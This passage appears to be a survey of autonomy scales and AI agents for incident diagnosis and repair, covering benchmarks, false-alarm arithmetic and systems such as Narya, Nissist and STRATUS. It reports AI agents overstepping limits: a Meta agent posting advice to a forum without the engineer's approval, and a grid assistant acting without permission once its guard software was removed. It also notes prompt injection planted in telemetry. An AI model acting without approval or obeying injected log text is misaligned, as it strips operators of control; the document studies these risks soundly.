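*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) uses one six-level scale for both routine work and faults, modelled on the scales for cars and aircraft. A Level 0 spacecraft can only put itself into a safe mode. At Level 1 it also keeps the ground informed of its situation. At Level 2 it forecasts risks and proposes remedies, but the ground has to start them. At Level 3 it acts on faults without approval and proposes plans for the mission. At Level 4 it carries out such plans and reports on them. At Level 5 it sets the mission's parameters itself and reports on request.

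The E2 spacecraft that replaces its own failed units fits this scale poorly. It has the freedom to handle faults of Level 3 but may lack the forecasting ability of Level 2. Baker and Phillips assume that software gains each ability before it gains permission to use it, but designers of fault protection have often given a simple mechanism a great deal of authority because there was no time for it to ask for permission.

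A follow-up, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), applies nearly the same wording to groups of spacecraft, to ground stations and to military planning across many assets. Ground stations need their own levels because a spacecraft's level describes only its independence from the ground. If software on the ground analyses the telemetry and chooses the commands, a Level 0 spacecraft could fly for months with hardly any human involvement. Similarly, in online services, an agent that obeys every instruction may be taking them from another agent.

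### The scales compared

| Scale | What it ranks | Levels | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How far a computer goes in choosing and carrying out an action, and what it reports | 10 | Researchers on people and automation |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The degree of automation at each of four stages | A separate level for each stage | Researchers and system designers |
| SAE J3016 | How much of the driving a car does, and whether a driver has to watch or take over | 6 | Carmakers and regulators |
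| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks an agent performs without its principal | 6 | Proposed for AI governance |
| Feng and colleagues | The role left to the user | 5 | Proposed for agent developers |
| Zhao and colleagues | What a system does without a new human decision | 5 | Used in their own survey of service operations |
| TM Forum | Which network tasks people and systems perform | 6 | Telecom operators and suppliers |
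| ECSS | How a spacecraft carries out routine operations | 4 | European space projects |
| Baker and Phillips | What a spacecraft can work out and do without the ground | 6 | Proposed for officials and the public |

An agent might investigate the payment latency on its own, draft the rollback and apply it once the engineer approves. It would be at Level 5 of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, Level 4 of 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, and L3 on the one by Zhao and colleagues. A spacecraft that needed approval for every remedy would reach only Level 2 on Baker and Phillips's scale.

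A change in the company's rules can also move the agent by different amounts on each scale. Suppose the company lets the agent perform rollbacks without asking, as long as it reports each one. The agent rises two levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, to 7, and one on Zhao and colleagues' scale, to L4. It may not move on Feng and colleagues' scale, because an agent that still turns to the engineer when it gets stuck remains at Level 4. An operator who relied on that scale alone could miss the most important change in the agent's permissions.

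A scale with more levels does not necessarily distinguish more finely between systems. Baker and Phillips note that a scale for unmanned vehicles from the US standards agency NIST runs from 0 to 10 but does not distinguish between several neighbouring levels. A NATO scale has only four levels, but it reserves the top one for autonomous systems that learn, a capability most other scales leave out.

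### The case against a single scale

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought levels encouraged people to assume that a machine takes over a whole task, works at one fixed level, and progresses through steps of increasing difficulty. It wanted designers to state how decisions and other mental work are divided between people and the computer, how that division changes during a mission and between ranks of command, and what trade-offs result.

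The payment agent illustrates the board's objection. A company might let the agent roll back releases on an ordinary night but only recommend a rollback during the holiday sales, when a mistake would cost far more. The company might also let the engineer on call approve a restart but require a manager to approve anything that affects refunds. No single level of autonomy describes this arrangement, although a short list of rules would.

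Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had trained their pilots to use a strict hierarchy of cockpit automation levels. The airlines dropped it because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that do not form a sequence. Their new policies let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is much weaker evidence than the airlines' experience, which came from training and daily use.

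Supporters of levels can reply that these objections apply only to rating a whole machine on one scale. The four-stage model has allowed a separate rating for each stage since 2000, and SAE ties its levels to particular functions and conditions. The reply is sound in principle, but separate ratings lose much of the appeal of levels. The company would need dozens of ratings for its payment agent to cover four stages, several kinds of action and two or three operating conditions, and it might do better to write down the agent's permissions instead.

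Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), arguing that autonomy combines at least two properties: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A system can have one without the other. An agent that diagnoses every incident correctly but has to wait for approval is self-sufficient but not self-directed, and may be underused. It is more dangerous for a system to be self-directed without being self-sufficient, like a restart rule that acts freely but cannot recognise a leak.

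Later authors mostly accept that there are several dimensions but disagree about which to use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent, alongside interaction with its environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, only some of which match these. Zhao and colleagues instead narrow autonomy to authority alone. Their scale is probably the most practical of these for someone running a live service, because operators can check an agent's permissions directly but have to judge how self-sufficient it is.

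Researchers on human performance have argued about whether levels of automation predict anything. In *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018), David Kaber, who had helped to develop the levels, criticised the evidence behind them, and other researchers replied in the same journal issue. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber was concerned that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. He still wanted to keep levels, arguing that designers find them handy and have no better replacement, and he called for more finely divided models. He also cited SAE's adoption of levels as a sign that they are useful.

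Jamieson and Skraaning accept most of his criticisms but draw a harsher conclusion. They argue that researchers have had some 65 years to show that levels predict how people perform, and that repeated failure to do so suggests the concept is faulty rather than lacking in detail. They also criticize the driving standard for leaving out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both intervene in the speed and steering that the levels are supposed to cover. They consider the standard a simplification that its stakeholders negotiated, and think it is not yet clear whether it can guide design.

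Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence is a reanalysis of a 2014 study by Onnasch and colleagues. That study combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. Most of the correlations between the level of automation and the outcomes were zero. In the nuclear experiment, operators were more aware of the situation when the procedures were more automated, the reverse of the 2014 finding.

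Five experiments are too few to establish that levels have no effect in complex work. The method counts only statistically significant differences, so a small experiment can produce a zero even when an effect exists. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about this method, and had not yet published the nuclear experiment. They also concede that levels may predict performance in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Their result still weakens any claim that a higher level will have known effects on the engineers who supervise an operations agent, because these engineers are more like nuclear operators than students in a laboratory.

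Endsley defended levels in the same journal issue, arguing in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* that the level remains a central design decision with important effects on people's awareness of the situation. The disagreement is partly about what a scale is for. A company has to decide whether its agent may roll back a release without asking, and L3 and L4 are convenient names for the two answers. These names can accurately describe what the agent is allowed to do even if they can't be used to predict how alert the engineer on call will be.

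Baker and Phillips expect their scale to be useful in explaining spacecraft to lawmakers and the public, and even in marketing, but say it gives designers and builders little help. It also leaves out the complexity of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its tasks, which they plan to add later. An operator comparing two products could make similarly limited use of autonomy levels, ruling out an unsuitable product before reading the permissions in detail.

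Some design decisions are not about how much autonomy an agent has. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one that communicates for the rest. They also had to consider whether one crew member should handle the exchange with an agent or whether everyone should be able to follow it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of autonomy.

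## Agents that answer queries

A query-answering agent starts work only when a person asks for something, and it stops once it has answered. It may run dozens of searches for one request and store the conversation for next time. An agent that can watch payment latency overnight and call an engineer if latency rises is a monitoring agent, because a change in latency, rather than a person, starts its next piece of work.

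A query-answering agent is therefore useful only once someone suspects a problem. The memory leak in the payment service could grow for days before anyone asked the agent about it, even though the agent was capable of finding it.

### From question to answer

If an engineer asks why payments have been slow since noon, the agent first has to work out which service and measurements to look at, over what period, and which earlier period counts as normal. It then uses tools, which are programs with fixed inputs, to look for telemetry, release records and any runbook for slow payments. The language model writes a request, such as one for memory use in the payment service from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m., and ordinary software runs it and returns the result. The model reads the result, then either makes another request or answers the engineer.

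Zhao and colleagues recommend placing a program between the model and its tools to check each request, remove passwords from the results, keep a record and enforce a budget. They also want each piece of evidence to include its service, time range, normal baseline and original query. An engineer who is told that memory use has grown since the release can then open the graph and check. Runbooks need a version and the date they were last validated, since a procedure that resolved one incident may be unsafe after the system changes. In its answer, the agent should separate observed facts from inferences and recommendations, and say when the evidence cannot settle the question.

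### Copilots and investigators

A copilot works on evidence that a person or a fixed program supplies. In one Microsoft study that Zhao and colleagues cite, a model suggested causes for more than 40,000 incidents from their titles and summaries alone. A read-only investigator chooses its own queries, basing each on what the last one returned. Given only a latency graph, a copilot can list the usual causes of slow payments. An investigator can go on to look up the release, check memory use, and then see whether other services show the same growth.

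The investigator's advantage seems to come mostly from the extra evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that, in comparisons on production incidents, gains came more from gathering evidence than from reasoning better over the same inputs. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of this, running nine agent designs on 500 faults deliberately introduced into a test application. With the same Qwen model, a design that reasoned over evidence extracted in advance named the right service in 45.8% of cases, at about one cent per case. A design that chose its own queries reached 79.2%, at 21 cents. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the queries may not explain the whole gap.

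The investigator has no more power to change the payment service than the copilot does, however well it diagnoses problems. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems, of which 14 were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and only two could make changes on their own authority.

Researchers disagree about how freely an agent should search for the cause of a fault. Lu and colleagues found that general-purpose agents with few constraints did better than all five designs built specifically to find root causes. *EviRCA* (2026) restricts the search because open-ended searching is costly and unstable. A fixed program detects and extracts the evidence, and the language model does only the final reasoning. Another system in Zhao and colleagues' survey located 64.01% of faults when it followed written procedures, compared with 35.50% for an agent that searched freely. These results conflict less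 than they seem to. Some of the constrained designs that did badly for Lu and colleagues fixed their hypotheses at the start or stopped after three retrievals, but a procedure can suggest where to look first and still allow further queries.

### How often the diagnoses are right

OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, contains 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The best agent at the time solved 11.34% of the cases. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, although *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models still solve well under half. The benchmark is easier than real work in some respects and harder in others. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), it gives the agent the period to search and the number of root causes, which an engineer on call would rarely know, but not the time the fault began or a period known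 to be healthy.

The first OpenRCA marks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, added the path by which each fault spread. They used faults that researchers had introduced on purpose, which let them trace the effects forward from a known cause instead of guessing backward from the symptoms. They then tested 11 leading models on 500 cases:

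| What the agent had to get right | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least one service where a root cause lay | 76.0% |
| Such a service, with a verified path from it to the symptom | 61.5% |
| The exact set of root causes | 20.7% |

In nearly one in five cases where an agent named a correct service, it could not show how the fault had led to the symptom. In the payment incident, such an agent could easily choose the wrong repair, since a restart and a rollback both target the right service.

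Lu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on OpenRCA 2.0, found the same weakness in a stronger agent. Their best combination, a general-purpose research agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, named a correct service in 90.0% of cases. This figure can't be compared with the 20.7% above, because the agent had to name only one service, even when a case had two root causes. They also scored the links that each agent drew between services, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented links. An agent that draws three links in a three-link chain and gets two right scores 0.67. The highest average for any agent was also 0.67, even counting only the cases where it had named a correct service. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet in the same design raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but hardly changed the link score.

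In 42.0% of Sonnet's failed investigations and 32.7% of Qwen's, the agent assumed the most prominent anomaly was the cause without checking whether it was a symptom, much like blaming checkout for the payment leak. In 30.0% of Sonnet's failures and 44.2% of Qwen's, it treated missing or flat data as a sign of health, although a service may stop reporting because it has failed. Investigations that ended in a wrong answer also tended to run longer, so a long search is no reason to trust the result.

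Agents also name causes that do not exist. ORCA-bench, a 2026 benchmark, sets 1,079 on-call engineering tasks on a live test system where agents can read telemetry and source code. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases on this benchmark. That figure is a maximum, not an average, and it comes from a single test system. Faults introduced for testing are also often simpler than real ones, which may develop slowly or overlap, so all these scores could overstate how well the agents would do in production. Newer models may do better, since those Lu and colleagues tested date from early 2026.

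### Assistants for a grid, a spacecraft and an X-ray facility

Outside online services, researchers have built query-answering assistants for settings where a wrong command could damage equipment. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes one for a power grid control room. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SpaceHMchat, which helps ground staff look after satellite power systems. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois.

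| Assistant | What it may read | What it may change | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Grid measurements and simulation results | Nothing without an operator's approval | A digital twin (a computer model supplied with measurements) of the Greek transmission network |
| Spacecraft | Power-system telemetry, past fault cases, manuals | Nothing on the spacecraft; it recommends maintenance to staff | A replica on the ground and a simulation |
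| X-ray facility | Electronic logbooks and technical documents | Nothing through document search; other agents at the facility control instruments | In use at the facility |

Besides reading data, the grid assistant can propose actions such as sending a notification. Its language model only picks tools from an approved list and fills in their inputs. Separate software blocks any action with side effects until the operator approves it, and copies every number in the answer directly from the calculation that produced it. These rules held in all 1,416 test runs across four models. The safety came from this software, not the model. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the software, the same model carried out the action without permission in all 45 runs that required approval, and the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers.

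However, the rules cannot make every answer useful. The main model completed 93.7% of tasks, and a correctly calculated number can still come from the wrong simulation. According to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), grid operators need calculated numbers because a language model's answers sound equally confident whether the figures are right or wrong, so the operator has to rerun the trusted program to check them. In the paper's test on scheduling electric-car charging, a model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that called an optimisation program.

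SpaceHMchat uses a different method for each job. To work out what the power system is doing, it follows a decision tree written by engineers, with steps such as checking whether the solar-panel voltage is above 1 volt, which indicates sunlight. It reached the right conclusion every time on this task. In anomaly detection, its success rate of over 99% measures how often it called the detection program properly, not how often the program found the anomaly. Its precision in identifying faults was over 90%, but this was on 17 types of fault that the team had created, and a satellite in orbit could develop others.

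Only the X-ray facility's assistant, of the three, has been in routine use. Zhao and colleagues treat deployment as evidence that people use a system, not that it improves results. Staff who search old logbooks through an agent may well save time, but only a comparison with their earlier searches would show how much, and whether they now miss anything.

### Wrong advice that a person carries out

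Query-answering agents typically cause harm when someone follows their bad advice. Fortune (2026) covered a meeting at Amazon about a series of outages on its retail site. The *Financial Times* had reported that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon disputes much of this account. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

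Amazon also says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Both the advice and the missing safeguard probably mattered. The outdated wiki page is a good candidate for the root cause under Zhao and colleagues' definition, since anyone could have corrected it before the tool read it.

An agent at Meta had even less direct power over the system that failed, and needed write access only to an internal discussion forum. The Information reported that an engineer asked the in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its reply on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee then acted on the advice and exposed large amounts of company data to engineers who had no permission to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but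 said no user data was mishandled.

Restricting the agent's permissions further would not have stopped the harmful change in either case, because the person who made it was already authorized to make it. Companies can limit how much damage one engineer's change can do, which also protects against mistakes made without AI. They also have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system suggests.

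### Whether read-only means safe

An agent with read-only access cannot roll back the wrong release, but it can still leak what it reads. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, collected the computer's stored settings instead and leaked live passwords. An operations agent could also leak passwords if it copies them from logs or settings into an answer or a shared incident report.

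Telemetry can also carry an attack, because logs often record text that outsiders typed, and an attacker could include instructions that the model mistakes for part of its task. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise treating all telemetry as untrusted data and filtering what the agent sends out. Where the model runs also matters, because an outside provider would receive whatever the agent reads. Du and colleagues recommend models that are reachable from the facility's isolated network, including ones the facility hosts itself.

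Queries cost money and can slow down the systems that answer them. The best agent in Lu and colleagues' study cost $4.64 per case at list prices. On the network Malik describes, which has about 3,000 incidents a day, it would cost nearly $14,000 a day, compared with about $630 with the cheaper model in the same design. These figures exclude the load on the telemetry store. During an outage, an agent that repeatedly scans a whole day of logs could delay the engineers' own searches, and one that queries the live payment database could slow payments further. Limits on each tool and a rule for stopping after repeated fruitless queries would contain both problems.

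A persuasive wrong diagnosis is harder to contain because permission settings can't detect it. Automatic checks help somewhat. Lu and colleagues added one that grounds the diagnosis in evidence and another that verifies it, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and benchmark. Engineers can also ask for the observation that would best distinguish the agent's explanation from the next most likely one. If the agent blames growing memory use on the new payment release, for example, they can look at servers still running the old version under the same traffic. Steady memory use there would support the diagnosis, while the same growth would suggest that a rollback is unlikely to help.

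## Agents that monitor and act on anomalies

A monitoring agent could catch a memory leak in a payment service before anyone asks about it. But it has to judge whether anything is wrong and whether the problem is worth acting on, which a query-answering agent can leave to the person asking.

### The monitoring loop

The agent repeats the same steps day and night. In the payment incident, one pass might go like this:

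1. The agent receives the payment service's memory use, latency and queue lengths.
2. A detector finds that memory use has climbed steadily for six hours.
3. The agent decides whether this matters. Memory use also climbs during the nightly backup, but it normally falls again afterwards, and this time it has not.
4. The agent looks for the cause by comparing servers on the new release with servers still on the old one.
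5. It stays silent, notifies the engineer on call, proposes a rollback or carries one out.
6. It checks whether memory use, latency and queues have returned to normal.

Most passes end at the second or third step because nothing is wrong. An agent that stays silent can continue watching and reconsider if memory use keeps climbing.

The last step is easy to do badly. Zhao and colleagues point out that a tool's report that it has carried out a change does not show that the service has recovered. The agent has to monitor the service itself long enough to see whether the leak returns after a restart.

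### Why a conventional detector often does the watching

Many designs detect anomalies with a conventional method, such as a fixed limit or a statistical model trained on normal behaviour, and use a language model only for later steps. Zhao and colleagues report that language models have had mixed success at finding anomalies directly in logs and measurements, and that using them this way is expensive. They find it more practical to have the language model write rules for a cheaper detector or narrow down the data it processes.

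Running every check through a language model costs far more than using the model only on alarms from a conventional detector. In Lu and colleagues' tests of diagnostic agents, the cheapest design cost about one cent per case. At that price, an agent that ran 100,000 checks a day through a language model would cost $1,000 a day for monitoring alone. If a conventional detector passed on 1,000 alarms, running the model on all of them would cost $10. A conventional detector also gives the same output for the same data, which makes its error rate easier to measure.

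*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of work to fault-tolerant control, which keeps an industrial plant running safely by compensating for a fault while it is present. Models trained on plant data detect the fault. Language-model agents then look up how the affected equipment connects to the rest of the plant and plan a recovery, which may be a series of commands or a new target value for a controller.

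A simulation runs the plan before it reaches the plant, and fixed checks compare the result with the plant's operating limits and its interlocks, which are safety devices that block dangerous combinations of actions. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. Because even a correct plan can arrive too late to help a chemical reactor, a separate safety system takes over if the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time.

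Vyas and colleagues tested the design on a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor, using two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The agents found valid recoveries fast enough for both processes. Both processes were simulated, so the tests provide little evidence of what would happen if the model used to check a plan differed from the real plant.

Conventional detectors can also go wrong, because the meaning of a signal can change. Engineers at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, give the example of a rule that flags processors when they slow down, which can be a sign that they are about to fail. If a later update deliberately slows processors to save energy, the rule will flag healthy machines. A language model that reads release notes might notice the change, but someone still has to correct the rule.

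### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have a low error rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it runs 100,000 checks a day, roughly enough to check 70 services once a minute, and ten of those checks coincide with a real fault. The detector raises an alarm for 99% of real faults (its sensitivity) and in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong (its false-positive rate).

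| | Checks a day | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 10 | 9.9 |
| No fault | 99,990 | 999.9 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,009.8 |

Only 9.9 of the 1,009.8 alarms, or about 1%, are real, even though the detector gives the right answer in 99% of checks. This is because healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by about 10,000 to one.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only one real alarm every ten days. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more. If the detector repeated each check before raising an alarm, and the two results were independent, only 1% of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. That would leave about 10 false alarms and 9.8 real ones, so about half would be real. In practice, repeated checks are seldom independent. A burst of holiday traffic that makes latency look abnormal will probably still be there a minute later.

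A language model could also filter the alarms. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, the engineer on call would receive about 50 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, along with about 9 real ones. This is much better, but five out of six interruptions would still be unnecessary, and the model would miss a real fault about every two days. An agent that restarted a service after each remaining alarm would carry out about 50 needless restarts a day.

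### When acting is worth the risk

A needless restart may be acceptable if it does little harm, but a needless rollback during the holiday sales may not be. Eric Horvitz described how to weigh such risks in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper on software that offers unrequested help. Oh and colleagues cite it for the principle that automated action must account for benefits, drawbacks and uncertainty.

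In its simplest form, the reasoning needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's diagnosis is right, *B* the benefit of acting if it is right, and *C* the cost of acting if it is wrong. Doing nothing serves as the baseline and counts as zero. Acting then brings an average benefit of *pB* and an average cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

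*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a correct rollback of the payment service would save 30 minutes of outage, while a mistaken one would cause 90 minutes. The agent should then act only if it is more than 75% sure the rollback is correct, because 90 / (30 + 90) = 0.75. If a mistaken rollback would instead damage stored orders and cause 2,970 minutes of outage, or about two days, the threshold rises to 2,970 / 3,000, or 99%, even if the agent's skill and evidence are the same.

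The rule also limits what an agent should do about an unverified alarm. If only 1% of alarms are real, *p* is 0.01, and with a benefit of 30 minutes the agent should act only if a mistake would cause less than about 18 seconds of outage. Few repairs are that harmless, but some precautions are, such as saving a copy of the logs. For anything riskier, the agent has to diagnose the problem first to raise *p*.

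Besides acting or doing nothing, the agent can usually ask someone. Suppose the engineer on call takes ten minutes to answer and always recognises a wrong diagnosis. Asking would save 20 minutes instead of 30 when the agent is right, and cause no outage when it is wrong. Acting at once is better than asking only if 30*p* − 90(1 − *p*) is greater than 20*p*, so *p* has to exceed 0.90, compared with 0.75 when the alternative is doing nothing. The
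 case for acting alone is stronger when the engineer takes longer to respond, which helps to explain why spacecraft out of radio contact are allowed to do more on their own than payment agents are.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. If an agent reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, the first example's rollback would appear to save an average of 18 minutes but would actually lose an average of 6. The remedy can also fail when the diagnosis is right, as when a restart targets the correct service but leaves the leak in place. An operator using the rule therefore needs a record of how often each action has worked.

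### Four systems that act

Some systems already carry out repairs themselves. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft built for Azure before today's language models. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that carries out Microsoft's written troubleshooting guides. STRATUS (2025) is a team of language-model agents that repairs faults and can undo its own changes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes an architecture for handling incidents on a large cloud network.

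| System | What starts it | What it can do | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narya | A prediction that a server will soon fail | Move customers' work, block or restart the server, or send it for repair | Production, from June 2019 |
| Nissist | An engineer's question | Carry out steps in the guides that its tools support | A study with 20 engineers |
| STRATUS | A fault in the system it watches | Make repairs that it can undo | Interactive test systems |
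| Network architecture | An incident signal | Change network devices, in approved types of incident | Production |

#### Narya

Narya has the strongest evidence of the four. It monitors the physical servers in Azure, each of which runs virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for customers. It predicts failures using 51 hand-written rules and a trained model that forecasts up to seven days ahead. For each server at risk, it chooses from a fixed set of responses. It can keep new virtual machines off the server, move existing ones to healthy servers, restart the operating system while preserving the virtual machines, send the server for diagnosis, or do nothing.

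Levy and colleagues thought the effect of a response was too hard to predict, so Narya tests responses by experiment. It randomly assigns servers with the same warning to different responses and counts how many virtual machines are interrupted afterwards. A more advanced version gradually shifts towards the response that has caused the fewest interruptions. It usually waits 10 to 30 days for a response to show its full effect, and keeps trying the other responses on a small share of servers in case conditions change.

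Some of the results surprised the engineers. For one disk fault, earlier tests had suggested that restarting the operating system would help. Narya tried this on 51 servers, and it failed on all of them because they did not meet the conditions for such a restart. For one type of storage delay, doing nothing seemed slightly better at first than moving the virtual machines. In late March 2020 moving them became consistently better, and Narya switched, which a fixed rule written in January would not have done. Levy and colleagues never established what had changed.

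Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26.2% compared with the fixed plan that Azure had used before. If it had used the best response to each warning from the start, the reduction would have been 35.4%. Narya had been in production for 15 months when the paper appeared, and its monthly reductions were mostly between 20% and 40%. The old plan also acted on predicted failures, and engineers had tuned it for years, so the 26.2% measures the benefit of choosing better responses, not the full benefit of predicting failures.

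Of the servers that Narya flagged, 79.5% had the suspected fault, far better than the 1% in the false-alarm calculation above, but Narya caught only 50.7% of the failures it was looking for. Levy and colleagues call the remaining 20.5% of flagged servers the false-positive rate. The calculation above uses that term for the share of healthy checks that raise an alarm, so its 1% false-positive rate is not comparable with Narya's 20.5%. Narya's false alarms are tolerable because many of its responses are mild. For example, moving a virtual machine to another server usually causes only a brief pause.

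Narya would not have caught the payment leak, since it dealt with failures caused by hardware and firmware. Levy and colleagues named memory leaks as a possible extension. People still analysed the experiments and updated the system, partly because a count of interruptions leaves out some of what annoys customers. The team began to monitor support requests for harm that the count had missed. Outdated rules sometimes flagged many servers in a short period, and the team limited how often Narya could act and added a separate detector to monitor it.

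Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues describe Microsoft's successor to this system in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. The successor has run since 2024, covers some software faults, and has cut reboots further, by more than 36%. When it cannot move a customer's virtual machine automatically, it notifies the customer and may give a deadline for moving it. Whether the system acts or notifies depends on what it is technically able to do as well as on its level of confidence.

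#### Nissist

Nissist divides Microsoft's troubleshooting guides into small steps, each with a purpose, an action and a link from each possible result to the next step. For example, an engineer reports that one service has lost its connection to another. Nissist finds the relevant step and runs a query on the network measurements, which returns mostly zeros for the last half hour. According to the guide, this result indicates a real problem that may affect other groups of servers, so Nissist checks those next. It continues until it resolves the incident or reaches a step its tools cannot carry out, which it passes to the engineer.

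An and colleagues gave 20 on-call engineers five incidents to resolve, some with Nissist and some by hand. With Nissist, 77% of attempts at the simpler incidents and 53% of attempts at the harder ones succeeded without human help. The time needed fell by 99% for the simpler incidents and 95% for the harder ones. The manual times include those of engineers who had to search through unstructured guides, which is slow, especially for new staff.

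The study did not test how Nissist would affect a live service if it followed an outdated guide or picked the wrong step. Zhao and colleagues also note that the study did not analyze rollback. They place Nissist at L4, the highest level on their scale, because it carries out supported actions without a new human decision. But Nissist starts only when an engineer asks a question, so its trigger makes it a query-answering agent, even though An and colleagues call its suggestions proactive. Its loop begins at diagnosis, after someone else has dealt with the false alarms.

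#### STRATUS

STRATUS handles faults from detection to repair. Read-only agents detect and diagnose faults, and a separate agent makes changes. Its main contribution is a conditional guarantee that a repair will leave the system no worse than before. STRATUS treats a repair as a transaction, a group of changes that either succeeds as a whole or has no lasting effect, and undoes the changes if the system's condition worsens.

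According to Zhao and colleagues, the guarantee depends on three assumptions: nobody else changes the system during the repair, undoing a change restores the earlier state, and the risk of each repair is bounded, for example by limiting how much the agent changes before it checks the result.

Each assumption could fail in the payment incident. A colleague might release a fix for the checkout service while the agent is working on payments. Rolling back a release may not restore orders that the new version stored in a different format, and undoing a repair cannot bring back customers who have left. The guarantee is also only that things will not get worse, so a restart that lowers latency for six hours without removing the leak would satisfy it.

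The STRATUS tests used interactive benchmarks, which are running systems with faults introduced by researchers. The tests did not measure whether the assumptions hold in production, where several teams and automatic tools may change the same system at once. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, raises the same concern about the wider field. It finds that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agents comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

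#### The network architecture

Malik's architecture divides the work among four agents. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system may handle that type. A planning agent chooses a remedy and sets the criteria in advance for success and for abandoning the attempt. An execution agent records the state of the device and makes the changes. A verification agent checks the device, watches it for a set period and starts a rollback if the repair has failed.

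The system handles more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It made needless repairs in less than 5% of cases, and Malik reports that none of them visibly affected customers. Malik's other paper gives a figure of 3,000 incidents a day for a network. If the system handled all of them, it could make up to 150 needless repairs a day.

These are production results, which STRATUS and Nissist lack, but they are hard to interpret. Malik does not state how many incidents the system handled or compare it with engineers working on the same incidents. The well-understood categories also have good written procedures, and engineers would probably resolve those incidents faster than the rest. Unfamiliar failures, and failures that involve both the network and the computers attached to it, still go to people. Narya's result is more convincing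 because it comes from random assignment, although the improvement is much smaller.

### Tests of initiative

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can notice a problem by itself. Each of its 1,000 cases gives an agent about 80 invented emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an office worker. They contain an obstacle that nobody has pointed out, such as a review that is holding up a project. The agent has to find the relevant documents, identify the obstacle, choose the right action from about 25, and fill in its details correctly.

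The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40%. Newer models would probably do better. For five leading models, 65% to 85% of failures to identify the obstacle involved the wrong root cause. When a model identified the obstacle but still failed to act correctly, it chose the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. More often, it left out an essential detail or got one wrong. An operations agent making this kind of error might correctly decide to roll back the payment service but choose the wrong version.

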